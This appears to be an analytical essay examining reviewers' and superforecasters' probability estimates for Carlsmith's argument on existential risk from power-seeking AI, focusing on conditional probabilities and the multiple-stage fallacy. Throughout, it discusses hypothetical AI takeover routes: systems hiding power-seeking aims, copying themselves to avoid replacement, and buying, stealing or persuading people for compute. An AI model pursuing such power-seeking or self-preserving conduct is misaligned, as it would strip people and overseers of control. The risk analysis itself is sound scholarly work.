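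Two other reviewers thought warning shots deserved more attention. In Carlsmith's summary, Nanda suggests treating them as a separate variable, and Kokotajlo argues that much of the optimism about AI depends on getting suitable warning shots, which might never come. Another example with made-up numbers shows why a separate variable might help. Suppose there is an even chance that small, early failures make people much more careful.

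| | People become more careful | They don't |
|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | 50% | 50% |
| Probability of a trillion-dollar failure | 40% | 90% |
| Probability that such a failure leads to disempowerment | 30% | 80% |
| Probability after assuming a trillion-dollar failure | 31% | 69% |

The overall score for High-Impact Failures is 65%. A reviewer who forgot to update would give Disempowerment the average of 30% and 80%, or 55%. But a trillion-dollar failure makes it more likely that people ignored the earlier ones, so the correct score for Disempowerment is also 65%. Conditioning raises the estimated probability of catastrophe here, whereas it lowered it in the first toy case.

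Carlsmith told Soares that he could think of three things that might link the premises in this way: Yudkowsky being right in general, a fast or concentrated take-off (a rapid rise in AI capabilities, or one that leaves them in few hands), and "general civilizational incompetence." The last two would make a large failure more likely and recovery harder. A reviewer who assumes High-Impact Failures should therefore consider both more likely. How much more depends on how likely the reviewer thinks large failures are without them.

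### Rivals and computing power

Aschenbrenner's confidence that people could contain a failure comes mostly from his view of competition. He sees human society as a collection of badly behaved agents that keep one another in check. His examples were China, a powerful agent whose aims he considered misaligned, and Amazon, a powerful company that society has managed to control. An APS system would also face competitors, including other AI systems working for its opponents. He thought a takeover could succeed only if one system leapt far ahead of everyone or many systems deceived people for years in a coordinated way.

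Carlsmith replied that neither is necessary. Humans compete fiercely with one another, and no single person has taken over the world, yet chimpanzees have almost no say in what happens to them. He imagined AI systems that each try to maximize clicks on a different website. They might hold one another in check indefinitely while people lost the ability to compete with any of them. On this view, competition protects people only if they and the tools they control remain strong competitors.

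He described two ways they might. People could learn to build aligned systems that keep up with the misaligned ones, or they could rely on other advantages, such as narrower AI tools, better cybersecurity and control of computing power. The Alignment Difficulty premise makes the first less likely but doesn't rule it out, since "much harder" doesn't mean impossible. Carlsmith suspected that he and Aschenbrenner mainly disagreed about the second, which he considered a temporary fix at best. Levinstein, who gave Disempowerment 50%, also wanted more discussion of the balance of power between aligned and misaligned systems, and of the advantages humans have besides intelligence.

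Aschenbrenner particularly emphasized computing power, because governments can control it by ordinary physical means. If a rogue system caused havoc, the US Navy could stop chip shipments, and missiles could destroy data centers. Carlsmith objected that training a system takes much more computing power than running it, so a trained system might be a serious threat without controlling a large share of the world's supply. It could also buy computing power, steal it or persuade people to provide it. It might be working for a company or a government, and other countries might not be sure enough of the danger to risk attacking it.

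This part of Aschenbrenner's review passes the test for conditioning quite well. He starts from a world where an AI system is already doing great damage and explains how people would stop it. Carlsmith questions whether the plan would work, but the earlier premises don't rule that out.

Two of Aschenbrenner's other reasons are harder to reconcile with the earlier premises. He didn't think it would be very hard to tell one AI system to fight another, and he found it implausible that many different systems would all fail in similar ways. Carlsmith pointed out that, by assumption, the system doing the fighting might also seek power, and that people would have to make it stronger for it to win. He also saw an obvious shared cause of failure. If nobody has worked out how to align APS systems, everyone who builds one will probably build a misaligned one. The Alignment Difficulty premise describes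 something close to this situation.

Aschenbrenner may still have been conditioning on the premise as he understood it. He wrote that the vast majority of his 40% for Alignment Difficulty was for subtle misalignment, and a subtly misaligned system might well fight when told to. If he did condition too weakly, replacing his 20% for Disempowerment with Carlsmith's 40% would double his total to about 1%.

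His 20% is harder to defend because the question covers a long period. High-Impact Failures requires damage on a large scale, perhaps spread over several incidents, and containing one of them doesn't prevent the next. If there were five chances for a system to take over before 2070, and their outcomes were independent, people would need about a 96% chance of stopping each one to have an 80% chance of stopping them all. Their later chances would improve if they learned from the first failure, so the argument again depends on whether they would heed a warning.

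### Which damage, and what kind of disempowerment?

Garfinkel had trouble scoring Disempowerment separately because he didn't know what kind of damage to picture. Suppose, for illustration, that half of all trillion-dollar failures are like financial crashes, with a 5% chance of leading to disempowerment, and half are like engineered pandemics, with a 55% chance. The average is 30%, which is also Garfinkel's score. Two reviewers who both assumed a trillion dollars of damage would answer 5% and 55% if one pictured only the first kind of failure and the other only the second.

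Carlsmith agreed that the premise was ambiguous. He added that AI systems might outgrow human institutions without causing damage, for example by building a very successful economy of their own and expanding into space before people could. A direct estimate of disempowerment, which Garfinkel would have preferred, would include cases like this.

Garfinkel was also unsure what disempowerment covers. Killing or imprisoning everyone obviously counts, but he couldn't tell whether the world of Robin Hanson's *The Age of Em* does, where computer emulations of human minds run the economy. Carlsmith answered that it depends on whether the emulations count as human and, if they don't, on how far people intended to hand over power. He considered it a borderline case if people lost power through a series of voluntary trades that they would have rejected on reflection.

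Garfinkel also didn't know whether to imagine a single disaster or a gradual loss of control, in which different systems remove a little human power each year. Carlsmith put most weight on two possibilities. In one, a few AI systems gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead in power large enough to dominate everyone else. In the other, misaligned systems around the world gain power separately over perhaps less than five years. He was more optimistic about slower versions, because people would have time to notice and coordinate. A reviewer who pictures a slow decline after a trillion dollars of damage could reasonably give Disempowerment a lower score than one who pictures a rapid takeover.

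Bales has since examined, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, what it means for AI to gain power and for humans to lose it, and when the first leads to the second. The paper's key terms include "power over" and "power to," roughly controlling others and being able to do things oneself. Under Garfinkel's benign dictator, people would lose most of their control over the system but might keep much of their ability to live as they choose. Garfinkel wasn't sure this would count as disempowerment, and Carlsmith was inclined to say that it wouldn't if people could still direct large resources as they liked. A reviewer who does count it will probably score Disempowerment higher and Catastrophe lower.

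### Scores that rise after a low one

If a reviewer mostly doubts one premise, their scores should rise once that premise is assumed true. Wallace's scores fit this pattern, with 30% for Alignment Difficulty and 95% for High-Impact Failures, as do Anonymous 1's, with 10% for High-Impact Failures and 90% for Disempowerment. The reviewers' reasons help show whether they were conditioning or just found the later premise easier to believe.

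Wallace's main reason for optimism about alignment was that people who can build an APS system will probably understand its goals. Carlsmith's summary adds that Wallace doubted developers would teach AI systems their goals through anything as crude as training data. Both reasons concern how easy alignment will be, so they don't help much once the form assumes that alignment is very hard. If both fail, the summary offers little reason to expect that a large failure would be avoided, so a score of 95% makes sense. The lower score of 75% for Disempowerment suggests that Wallace saw some further chance of recovery, but the summary gives no reason for it.

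Anonymous 1 expected warning shots and corrective feedback to prevent high-impact failures. This is compatible with Alignment Difficulty, since people can respond to small accidents even when alignment is hard. Once a trillion-dollar failure has happened, those defenses have presumably failed, so the reviewer's 90% for Disempowerment makes sense. Anonymous 1 also thought that making AI systems more capable might require better control over their decisions. The summary doesn't link this reason to a particular premise, but if it lowered the score for High-Impact Failures, the reviewer had not fully assumed Alignment Difficulty, because better control would make alignment easier.

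Because the two scores are linked, we can learn only so much by correcting one of them. Changing only Anonymous 1's score for High-Impact Failures, from 10% to Carlsmith's 65%, would raise the total from 2.3% to about 15%. But the reviewer's 90% for Disempowerment may apply only to rare failures that get past strong defenses. If large failures were more common, many of them might be easier to contain, and the reviewer could reasonably lower that score. In the extreme case, people would contain all the additional failures and the total would stay at 2.3%.

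## The two lowest estimates

David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, gave a total of 0.00002%. His scores were low for Incentives (20%) and extremely low for Alignment Difficulty (0.1%) and Disempowerment (0.5%), whereas Anonymous 1 gave only one very low score. Anonymous 2, the academic computer scientist, gave a total below 0.001%, with tiny scores for Disempowerment and Catastrophe.

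Thorstad's estimates of 75% for Timelines and 98% for Catastrophe are both higher than Carlsmith's. He thinks people will probably be able to build APS systems by 2070, and he agrees that losing power to them would be terrible. His doubts concern the premises between these two. According to Carlsmith's summary of the reviews, Thorstad wanted a more positive argument for instrumental convergence, the idea that power is useful for so many goals that very different agents will pursue it, and he doubted that disempowerment would be permanent.

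### How much power would an AI system want?

Thorstad has since developed the first of these doubts at length in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026). He distinguishes between power being useful to an agent, the agent pursuing power, and the agent pursuing so much of it that success would permanently disempower humanity. He accepts that power is useful for many goals, but he thinks Carlsmith's argument needs the much stronger claim that a wide range of intelligent agents would pursue power to a catastrophic degree.

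His example is money, which would help him achieve many of his goals. He still wouldn't rob a bank, even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law. He might bend these scruples now and then, but he wouldn't abandon them, even for a large gain. Very few people want to rule the world, partly because most find the prospect unappealing.

Thorstad expects AI systems to be misaligned to some degree. A system that cares slightly too much about people drinking green tea is misaligned but threatens no one. To threaten humanity, a system would have to care far too little about people losing power, or care so much about something else that this loss hardly mattered to it.

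Thorstad doubts that training will produce such systems. The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagined a superintelligent system that is told to cure cancer quickly and gives everyone tumors so that it can test treatments. Thorstad asked the language model GPT-4o to suppose it was a superintelligent computer with that sole aim. It listed sensible strategies, and when he suggested inducing tumors, it refused on moral grounds. He concludes that we can't just assume a far more capable system would take a badly worded goal so literally.

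An earlier paper, *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad, 2024), calls this the "wise fool" problem. Theorists imagine an AI system clever enough to defeat humanity from a weak starting position but too crude to understand or respond to the reasons not to.

Both papers also criticize mathematical attempts to prove that AI systems will seek power. The best known is a set of theorems that Alexander Turner and colleagues published in 2021. The theorems cover every way of shuffling an agent's rewards among its possible states, and show that actions that keep more options open are usually at least as good as those that keep fewer. Suppose an agent can end up in any of four states, one of which is being shut down. If we shuffle four different rewards among them, shutdown gets the highest reward in only a quarter of the arrangements, so most such agents would avoid it.

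Thorstad replies with a thought experiment he calls Dreamland. Designers replace the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can never leave. With 97 of these and the three other states, the same method implies that the agent would choose a harmless state in 97% of arrangements. Either this is right and designers have an easy fix, or it is wrong because a sophisticated agent would see that all the sheep-counting states are much the same, in which case we can learn little about how a trained agent will behave by counting states. He adds that he is not likely to harm an old lady just because there are many more ways to harm her than to help her across the street.

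### Replies to Thorstad

The Dreamland argument weakens the theorems more than it weakens Carlsmith's case, which rests mainly on an informal argument about agents that plan. Defenders of the informal argument have several answers to Thorstad.

According to *Instrumental Convergence*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, the danger comes from indifference, not malice. Drivers have different destinations, but almost all have to stop for fuel. A superintelligent system with strange goals could likewise take resources that people depend on without wanting to dominate anyone. This answers Thorstad's remark that few people want to rule the world, but not his main question of why a system that understands people so well would be so indifferent to them.

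A better answer is that a system can understand a moral reason without caring about it. Thorstad separates moral understanding from moral motivation, and he accepts that someone could argue superintelligent systems would lack the motivation. His conversation with GPT-4o is mainly evidence of understanding. He also points out that a system aiming to disempower humanity would have good reason to hide that aim. Such a system would give the same answer about the tumors as a trustworthy one.

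Thorstad also tests a stronger claim than some of Carlsmith's premises require. He asks whether "a wide range" of agents would pursue catastrophic amounts of power, but High-Impact Failures requires only that some deployed systems do serious damage. If developers deployed 1,000 systems and each had an independent 0.1% chance of wanting total control, the chance that at least one did would be 63%. However, a single rogue system would face 999 others that didn't share its aim, which is a reason to give Disempowerment a low score.

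Carlsmith has since conceded part of Thorstad's point. He wrote that arguments for AI risk rarely examine the trade-offs a system would face in deciding whether to seek power, and that his own report was "somewhat guilty in this respect."

The larger problem for Thorstad's 0.1% is that Alignment Difficulty sets no minimum for how much power a system would seek. A system that copies itself to another computer to avoid being replaced could count, even if it doesn't try to govern anyone. Thorstad has "no doubt" that some misalignment may arise and escape detection. He could still think that safe systems won't be much harder to build, but 0.1% puts the odds at 999 to 1 against Alignment Difficulty.

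In his papers, Thorstad concludes that the leading arguments fail to establish that AI systems would pursue catastrophic amounts of power, but he doesn't try to justify odds like those. Someone who accepts his conclusion could reasonably give Alignment Difficulty 10%, or 2%. To justify 0.1%, they would also need strong evidence that alignment will be fairly easy, and Thorstad's evidence from language models is only suggestive.

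### Replacing Thorstad's scores with Carlsmith's

Carlsmith's product is about 233,000 times Thorstad's. Carlsmith's score for Alignment Difficulty is 400 times as high and his score for Disempowerment 80 times as high, while the other four premises together contribute a factor of about seven. The next table shows Thorstad's product with some of his scores replaced by Carlsmith's.

| Scores changed | Thorstad's total |
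|---|---|
| None | 0.00002% |
| Disempowerment from 0.5% to 40% | 0.002% |
| Alignment Difficulty from 0.1% to 40% | 0.009% |
| Both | 0.7% |
| Both, and Incentives from 20% to 80% | 2.8% |

A failure to condition probably does not explain Thorstad's 0.1% for Alignment Difficulty. He had to assume only that people can build APS systems and have strong incentives to do so. These assumptions suggest that developers might be in a hurry, but they are weak evidence about whether the systems would seek power. His score must mostly reflect his beliefs about AI or how he read the premise.

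A conditioning failure is more plausible in the disempowerment score, because that premise comes after four others. But correcting that score alone leaves Thorstad's total at 0.002%, still more than 200 times lower than Garfinkel's. Even setting all of the last three premises to 100% raises it only to 0.015%.

The Incentives estimate matters less to the total, but 20% now looks too low. The 2024 paper mentions the possibility that nobody able to build APS systems would have strong incentives to do so. The 2026 paper omits this from its list of possible objections. AI companies now compete to sell agents that plan and carry out long tasks, so people clearly want something close to an APS system.

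Some readers objected to how extreme the numbers were. One commenter on Carlsmith's post laughed at the 0.00002% and told people to practice calibration. Another replied that extreme probabilities are fine in principle, since the probabilities of millions of distinct outcomes must add up to one, but still found some of the reviewers' numbers ridiculous. A third thought people should be more hesitant to give very low scores than very high ones when the scores will be multiplied. Giving a step 100% has the same effect as leaving it off the list, which nobody would find controversial, while giving it 0.1% caps the total at 0.1%.

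Thorstad may not attach much importance to the exact figure. He said in an online discussion that he thinks stating such probabilities is often harmful.

### One chance in 200 after a trillion dollars of damage

A score of 0.5% for Disempowerment means that people permanently lose power in only one in 200 futures where misaligned systems have already done a trillion dollars of damage. Even Aschenbrenner gave Disempowerment a probability of 20%.

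A trillion dollars of damage is far short of the end of civilization, so a fairly low score is reasonable. But in the earlier example with five independent chances to take over, Thorstad's figure requires people to have about a 99.9% chance of stopping each one, compared with 96% for Aschenbrenner's.

He seems to have assumed the damage when he chose that score, judging by his scores on either side. If he thinks AI systems hardly ever seek power, his estimate for High-Impact Failures with nothing assumed would presumably be tiny, but he gave it 30%. His 98% for Catastrophe makes sense only if he assumed that people had lost power. It would be odd to condition on the earlier premises for those two questions but not for the one in between.

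Thorstad's written reasons don't settle the matter, because someone skeptical of permanent disempowerment could be picturing a damaged world that recovers or not picturing any damage. Open Philanthropy told reviewers that short answers were fine and that they needn't repeat points already discussed, so the lack of a fuller explanation isn't strong evidence of a mistake. Both of his later papers present Carlsmith's premises as unconditional claims, but each has a footnote explaining that Carlsmith conditions every premise on the earlier ones, so Thorstad clearly knows the difference. Dropping the conditions is harmless in those papers because he criticizes the support for particular premises and doesn't calculate an overall probability.

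His distinction between pursuing some power and pursuing a catastrophic amount suggests one way to defend the 0.5%. A system might grab enough power to do a trillion dollars of damage but have no interest in controlling humanity. This reason passes the test for conditioning because it starts from the assumed world. However, the assumptions also weaken it. Thorstad reassures readers by comparing AI systems to a man who wouldn't rob a bank, but at this point in the questionnaire, reviewers must assume that AI systems have already done something comparable to robbing one. The systems may still not want to control humanity, but we should be less confident in their restraint than before.

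Thorstad may also have counted this doubt twice. If he gave Alignment Difficulty 0.1% because he thinks AI systems wouldn't seek catastrophic amounts of power, the form's instructions required him to set much of that reason aside when he scored Disempowerment. Using it again to justify his 0.5% there would count at least part of it twice.

### A small doubt about one's own view

The lower a reviewer's early scores are, the more the reviewer should learn from assuming that those premises are true. Suppose a reader agrees with Thorstad but thinks there is one chance in 10,000 that Kokotajlo is right about every premise after Timelines. If Kokotajlo is right, the chance that Incentives, Alignment Difficulty and High-Impact Failures are all true is 61%. If Thorstad is right, it is 0.006%. Once the reader assumes all three, the two views become about equally likely:

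0.01% × 61% ≈ 0.006% and 99.99% × 0.006% ≈ 0.006%

The reader's scores should then look like this.

| Premise | Thorstad's score | Score with a small doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 75% | 75% |
| Incentives | 20% | 20% |
| Alignment Difficulty | 0.1% | 0.13% |
| High-Impact Failures | 30% | 45% |
| Disempowerment | 0.5% | 48% |
| Catastrophe | 98% | 98% |
| Total | 0.00002% | 0.004% |

The doubt barely affects Alignment Difficulty but multiplies the score for Disempowerment by almost 100. Someone who forgot to update on the earlier premises would miss nearly all of this increase. The total is still only 0.004%, and to reach 1%, the reader would have to give Kokotajlo's view about a 2.4% chance of being right.

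The same arithmetic shows how much confidence Thorstad's scores imply. His scores imply a 0.00003% chance of disempowerment if APS systems become possible, while Kokotajlo's imply 58%. If Thorstad's scores already allow for the possibility that Kokotajlo is right, he must give it less than one chance in 1.9 million, which is far too confident for a question on which well-informed people disagree this much. The most likely explanation for his low total is therefore a real and very confident disagreement about whether AI systems would seek power. He probably also updated too little when he scored Disempowerment, which would have lowered the total further.

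### What Anonymous 2 may have meant

Anonymous 2 gave Incentives 50%, High-Impact Failures more than 80%, Disempowerment far below 1% and Catastrophe far below 0.1%. If we set every score, including the missing one for Alignment Difficulty, as high as these answers allow, the product is:

100% × 50% × 100% × 100% × 1% × 0.1% = 0.0005%

The reviewer's total of less than 0.001% fits the scores, whatever the missing one would have been.

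At face value, Anonymous 2's Catastrophe score means that if AI systems permanently took power from almost everyone, there would be less than one chance in 1,000 that this was an existential catastrophe. The next lowest score was Aschenbrenner's, at 50%. Thorstad mentions a few philosophical views that could support a score as low as Anonymous 2's: that creating additional happy people doesn't make the world better, that our descendants might suffer, and that whatever replaces us might be wiser and more numerous. But Anonymous 2 would have to be more than 99.9% sure that some such view made the loss of human power acceptable, and none of these views appears among the objections in Carlsmith's summary. Real optimism is therefore unlikely to explain the score.

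It is more likely that Anonymous 2 gave the unconditional probability of an existential catastrophe. Suppose AI systems disempower humanity in five of every million futures, and all five are catastrophes. The chance of disempowerment is then far below 1%, the chance of catastrophe is far below 0.1%, and the total is below 0.001%. All three figures match what Anonymous 2 wrote. But the correct score for Catastrophe would be 100%, because it covers only the five futures in which people have lost power.

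Anonymous 2 may have misread the question, as Carlsmith suspected, or understood it but failed to assume disempowerment. The answers look the same in both cases. The mistake's effect on the total depends more on how the reviewer arrived at that total. If the reviewer multiplied the scores, the total counts the rarity of disempowerment twice, and changing Catastrophe to 95% would raise the highest possible product from 0.0005% to about 0.5%. If the reviewer judged the total directly, the mistake under Catastrophe didn't affect it.

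The Disempowerment score is harder to explain as a failure to condition on the earlier premises, because Anonymous 2 considered them fairly likely. If Carlsmith's 40% is used for the missing Alignment Difficulty score, the first four premises have at least a 16% chance of all being true. Assuming them could raise a consistent reviewer's estimate of disempowerment by at most a factor of about six, for example from 0.1% to about 0.6%. The factor could be 100 times larger if the Timelines answer meant "above 0.99%," but a reviewer who meant 1% would probably have written "1%."

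This leaves real optimism about recovery as a serious possibility. According to Carlsmith's summary, Anonymous 2 thought warning shots and corrective feedback might come from human misuse of AI. Criminals or hostile governments could do enough harm with AI to make people build strong defenses, which would also work against misaligned systems. Unlike Anonymous 1, who expected warning shots to prevent trillion-dollar failures, Anonymous 2 expected such failures to happen and people to recover from nearly all of them. Even so, a score far below 1% requires much more confidence in people's defenses than this argument supports.

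Anonymous 2 may also have mistakenly counted misuse under High-Impact Failures, including cyberattacks or fraud by people using obedient AI systems as well as harm from misaligned ones. That would help explain both the score above 80% and why the reviewer then considered disempowerment by AI so unlikely.

The reviewer mainly objected that the report's framing neglects the correlation between existential catastrophes from misuse and from misalignment. The two risks plausibly share causes, such as poor security and weak oversight. Suppose oversight is equally likely to be weak or strong. If it is weak, there is a 60% chance of serious misuse and a 10% chance of a takeover by misaligned systems. If it is strong, the chances are 10% and 1%.

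With nothing assumed, the chance of a takeover is 5.5%. Serious misuse makes it 86% likely that oversight is weak, which raises the chance of a takeover to 8.7%. But if the misuse also frightens people into reforms that halve that risk, the chance falls to about 4.4%, below the original 5.5%. Carlsmith left misuse out of his premises, so Anonymous 2 had no premise under which to score either effect.

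## The superforecasters who were asked about conditioning directly

Good Judgment asked 21 superforecasters whether their scores multiplied to a total they believed, a question that was not on Open Philanthropy's form for the twelve reviewers. Carlsmith later added the superforecasters' results to his collection. The FTX Future Fund started the project in 2022, and Open Philanthropy took it over with a $231,000 contract after the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed.

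### Two rounds of forecasts

In September 2022, Good Judgment collected forecasts from 21 superforecasters working alone, ten of whom it classed as AI experts and eleven as non-experts. It then posted the questions on a platform where they could work as a team, challenge one another and revise their forecasts. Other superforecasters also added their own. In May 2023, Good Judgment reopened the questions for a final update and took the median of everyone's latest forecasts.

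| | Working alone, September 2022 | After teamwork, May 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 67.5% | 80% |
| Incentives | 85% | 90% |
| Alignment Difficulty | 50% | 58% |
| High-Impact Failures | 30% | 25% |
| Disempowerment | 13.5% | 5% |
| Catastrophe | 76.5% | 40% |
| *Product of the six medians* | *0.9%* | *0.2%* |
| *Median stated overall figure* | *0.3%* | *1%* |

The superforecasters' final scores for the first three premises are all higher than Carlsmith's and multiply to 42%, twice his 21%. Their scores for the last three multiply to 0.5%, compared with his 25%. Their lower total therefore comes entirely from the last three premises, where a conditioning failure would distort the scores most, but where beliefs about warning shots, governments and recovery also matter most.

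The medians for the last three premises fell between the two rounds. If many forecasters had realized during the discussion that they had been picturing an undamaged world, at least the Disempowerment median would probably have risen. The drop is therefore evidence against conditioning failure, but it is weak because the newcomers may have changed the medians and people don't always correct this kind of mistake even when someone points it out.

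Working alone, the superforecasters disagreed with one another about as much as Carlsmith's reviewers did. Their overall figures ranged from zero to 15%, and the smallest above zero was 0.000002%. We can multiply the scores of 19 of the 21, because Non-expert 8 skipped Alignment Difficulty and Expert 10 gave two sets of scores for two definitions of strategic awareness, which Carlsmith averaged. If all 19 had given the last three premises 100%, their totals would range from about 1% to 81%, a factor of 65, so nearly all of the original spread comes from those three premises.

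### The added question

Good Judgment's survey was very similar to Open Philanthropy's but added a question at the end. The question described the worry that splitting an argument into many premises lowers the final probability, and gave two possible reasons: forecasters might not fully assume the earlier premises or allow for the correlations between them, and they might avoid scores as extreme as a premise deserves. It then asked forecasters whether the product of their scores differed significantly from the probability they would have given directly, and if so, in which direction.

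The comparison is useful because it separates people who believe their low total from people who are surprised by it. niplav (2024) raises the same issue for forecasting in general, asking whether multiplied conditional estimates usually come close to the true probability and whether they are more accurate than direct ones. The blogger answers that breaking questions down is "unreasonably effective," despite good arguments against it.

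The question has some weaknesses as a test of the bias. The forecasters had already written down six scores when they read it, and anyone who had multiplied them would find it hard to say what they would have guessed otherwise. Describing the bias first may also have encouraged some people to report it. If someone reported a gap between their guess and the product, either number could be wrong. A better test would have asked some forecasters for the overall probability before they saw the six premises.

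Seventeen of the superforecasters agreed to make their reviews public, and four declined. The public spreadsheet of their scores has no column for the new question, but it lists everyone's stated overall figure. Those figures can't replace answers to the question, because a forecaster could report the product of their scores as the total and still say that a direct estimate would have been higher. They do show which forecasters gave a total that differs from that product.

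### Totals that don't match the scores

For 13 of the 21, the overall figure is close to the product, usually within rounding. Four more can't be checked properly: Expert 10, Non-expert 8, a forecaster who wrote only "less than 1%," and another who gave "20% or around 0%." The table shows the remaining four.

| Forecaster | High-Impact Failures | Disempowerment | Catastrophe | Product of all six scores | Stated overall figure |
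|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 4 | 7% | 5% | 6% | 0.007% | 5% |
| Expert 9 | 40% | 15% | 10% | 0.4% | 15% |
| Non-expert 1 | 50% | 20% | 98% | 2.8% | 5% |
| Non-expert 6 | 100% | 20% | 99% | 16% | 12% |

Three of the four forecasters stated a total above the product of their scores, as expected from the multiple-stage fallacy. Non-expert 6's total was below the product. This forecaster also gave 100% to both Alignment Difficulty and High-Impact Failures, so at least one participant was willing to give extreme scores.

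Expert 4 shows the clearest signs, of everyone who scored the report, of not conditioning each premise on the earlier ones. If this forecaster's scores were conditional, the first four premises would have only a 2.4% chance of all being true, so the total could not be 5%. The scores make much more sense as marginal probabilities, with a 7% chance of a trillion-dollar failure, a 5% chance of disempowerment and about the same chance of catastrophe.

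On that reading, Expert 4 should have given a large failure a conditional score of about 21%, because the first three scores multiply to 34% and the overall chance of a large failure is 7%. Disempowerment would then be 5/7, or about 71%, and Catastrophe would be close to 100%. With these changes, the six scores multiply to the stated 5%. Someone who saw only the original six scores would have calculated a risk 700 times too low.

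Expert 9's numbers are harder to interpret. The first five scores multiply to about 4%, so the stated overall figure of 15% is also impossible if the scores are conditional. Treating the last scores as marginal doesn't explain the 15%, because a 10% chance of catastrophe is still lower. The overall figure may include routes that the premises leave out, or Expert 9 may have judged it separately without checking it against the scores.

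Non-expert 10's overall answer, "20% or around 0%", may also reflect confusion about what to assume. This forecaster gave Catastrophe 20%, and their six scores multiply to about 0.0002%, so the two figures in the answer could be the chance of catastrophe with and without assuming the other five premises.

Most of the superforecasters seem to have avoided the crudest version of this mistake. A catastrophe of the kind described can't be more likely than the disempowerment that causes it, so a marginal score for Catastrophe should never be higher than the score for Disempowerment. Seventeen of the 21 scored Catastrophe higher, though Expert 4 did so by only one point. The other 16 must have assumed disempowerment at least to some extent when they scored Catastrophe. We can't tell from this how well they conditioned Disempowerment on a trillion dollars of damage, which affects most of their totals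 more.

### Why the medians don't multiply to 1%

The May 2023 medians multiply to about 0.2%, but the median overall figure is 1%. That figure makes catastrophe more likely than disempowerment, which has a probability of about 0.5% if we multiply the first five medians. A single forecaster with these numbers would be contradicting themselves, but a group can produce them even if every member is consistent.

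Suppose three people score two premises and condition perfectly. Ana doubts only the second premise, Ben doubts only the first, and Cal doubts both.

| | First premise | Second premise | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 90% | 20% | 18% |
| Ben | 20% | 90% | 18% |
| Cal | 20% | 20% | 4% |
| *Median of the column* | *20%* | *20%* | *18%* |

The two median scores multiply to 4%, but the median of the three people's products is 18%. If Cal gives both premises 90% instead, the median scores rise to 90% each and multiply to 81%, while the median of the products is still 18%. The product of medians can therefore be too low or too high, depending on which people give low scores to which premises.

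The first round shows how large this effect can be with real forecasts. For the 19 superforecasters whose scores we can multiply, the product of the six medians is about 0.9%, almost six times the median of their individual products, which is 0.16%. The product of the medians is higher because many forecasters gave very low scores to one or two premises, but not to the same ones, so the medians don't reflect most of these low scores.

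In the final round, the gap is about the same size but in the opposite direction. It could come from the same arithmetic, from forecasters who, like Expert 4, stated totals well above their products, or from different people answering different questions. The May 2023 results contain only medians, so we can't separate these explanations. We shouldn't treat the fivefold gap as a measurement of the multiple-stage fallacy, since the same method applied to the first round gives a threefold gap the other way.

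### A forecast without the six premises

Good Judgment also asked four questions that avoid Carlsmith's premises. In May 2023 the superforecasters' median probabilities of AGI were 12% by 2043, 40% by 2070 and 60% by 2100. Assuming AGI by 2070, they gave a 6% chance that humanity would go extinct or have its potential drastically curtailed by 2200 because it lost control of AGI.

If we multiply 40% by 6%, we get a 2.4% chance that AGI arrives by 2070 and leads to such a catastrophe by 2200. This is compatible with the 1% estimate for Carlsmith's question, which has a deadline 130 years earlier.

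The gap looks more serious if we compare estimates that assume the technology has arrived. The six-premise medians, leaving out Timelines, multiply to 0.26%, while forecasters gave 6% on the single question about AGI, about 23 times as much. A critic of the six-step method could argue that forecasters see a much larger risk when they aren't asked to break it into steps.

However, the end dates could explain most of this difference. By the superforecasters' medians, AGI is more than twice as likely to arrive between 2043 and 2070 as before 2043. If it arrived in that period, a catastrophe would have less than 27 years to happen before Carlsmith's 2070 deadline but well over a century before 2200. If AGI arrived in 2055 and the 6% were spread evenly over the years to 2200, only about 0.6% would fall before 2070. The risk might well be concentrated soon after AGI arrives, which would make the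 share before 2070 larger, but nobody asked the superforecasters about this.

The events are also different. The AGI question covers any loss of control that ends in extinction or drastically reduced potential, including routes where one of Carlsmith's premises is false. It also concerns AGI rather than APS systems. The superforecasters thought APS systems were twice as likely as AGI by 2070, and Carlsmith wasn't sure the definitions differ enough to justify such a large gap. If AGI is the more demanding threshold, it is probably also more dangerous, which is another reason to expect a higher risk once it arrives.

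Forecasts of AI can change a great deal with the wording and the method. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a separate project from 2022, the median superforecaster gave transformative AI a 3.75% chance of arriving by 2070, according to *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*. Transformative AI usually means AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. A model by the researcher Ajeya Cotra gave about 35%, roughly nine times as high, when it used the superforecasters' own forecasts as inputs. Cotra's model doesn't multiply a list of premises, so this isn't a counterexample to the multiple-stage fallacy, but it shows that breaking a question down can raise the answer.

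### Why Carlsmith changed his mind only a little

Carlsmith wrote that he had updated somewhat toward the superforecasters, but not heavily. The written arguments in their reviews hadn't moved him much, and he was unsure how far to defer to the numbers alone, especially on long-term questions, where superforecasters have less of a track record. He had also already taken into account that many thoughtful people consider AI less dangerous than he does.

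His third reason limits how much the results should have moved him, but it can't justify ignoring them. As he acknowledged, if high numbers from the superforecasters would have made him more worried, low numbers have to make him less worried. How much less depends on what he expected. As a made-up example, suppose he started at 10%, thought there was an 80% chance that the superforecasters' estimate would be lower than his, and would have moved to 14% if it wasn't. His estimate after the lower result should then be 9%, because 80% × 9% + 20% × 14% = 10%. Carlsmith made no explicit forecast beforehand, but looking back, he thinks he would have considered a lower result more likely.

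He was particularly reluctant to defer on Catastrophe. It seemed to him largely a question of philosophy and ethics whether AI systems permanently taking power from nearly everyone would be an existential catastrophe. Skill at predicting elections or wars doesn't obviously help answer that question.

The split in the first-round scores for Catastrophe supports him. Nine superforecasters gave it 95% or more, and eight gave it 20% or less. The median was 20% among the AI experts and 95% among the non-experts, although expertise in AI doesn't seem very relevant to the ethical question. Some of the superforecasters who gave low scores may have misread the premise rather than disagreed about ethics. Expert 1, for instance, gave both Disempowerment and Catastrophe 0.1%, which resembles Anonymous 2's pattern of giving the unconditional chance of catastrophe.

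But this premise explains only a small part of the disagreement about the total. Replacing the group's 40% with Carlsmith's 95% raises the product of its medians from 0.2% to 0.5%, still a tenth of his original estimate. Seven of the 19 superforecasters whose scores we can multiply gave Catastrophe 20% or less. Changing those seven scores to 95% raises the median of the 19 products even less, from 0.16% to 0.23%. Disempowerment matters much more, because Carlsmith's score for it is eight times the group's.

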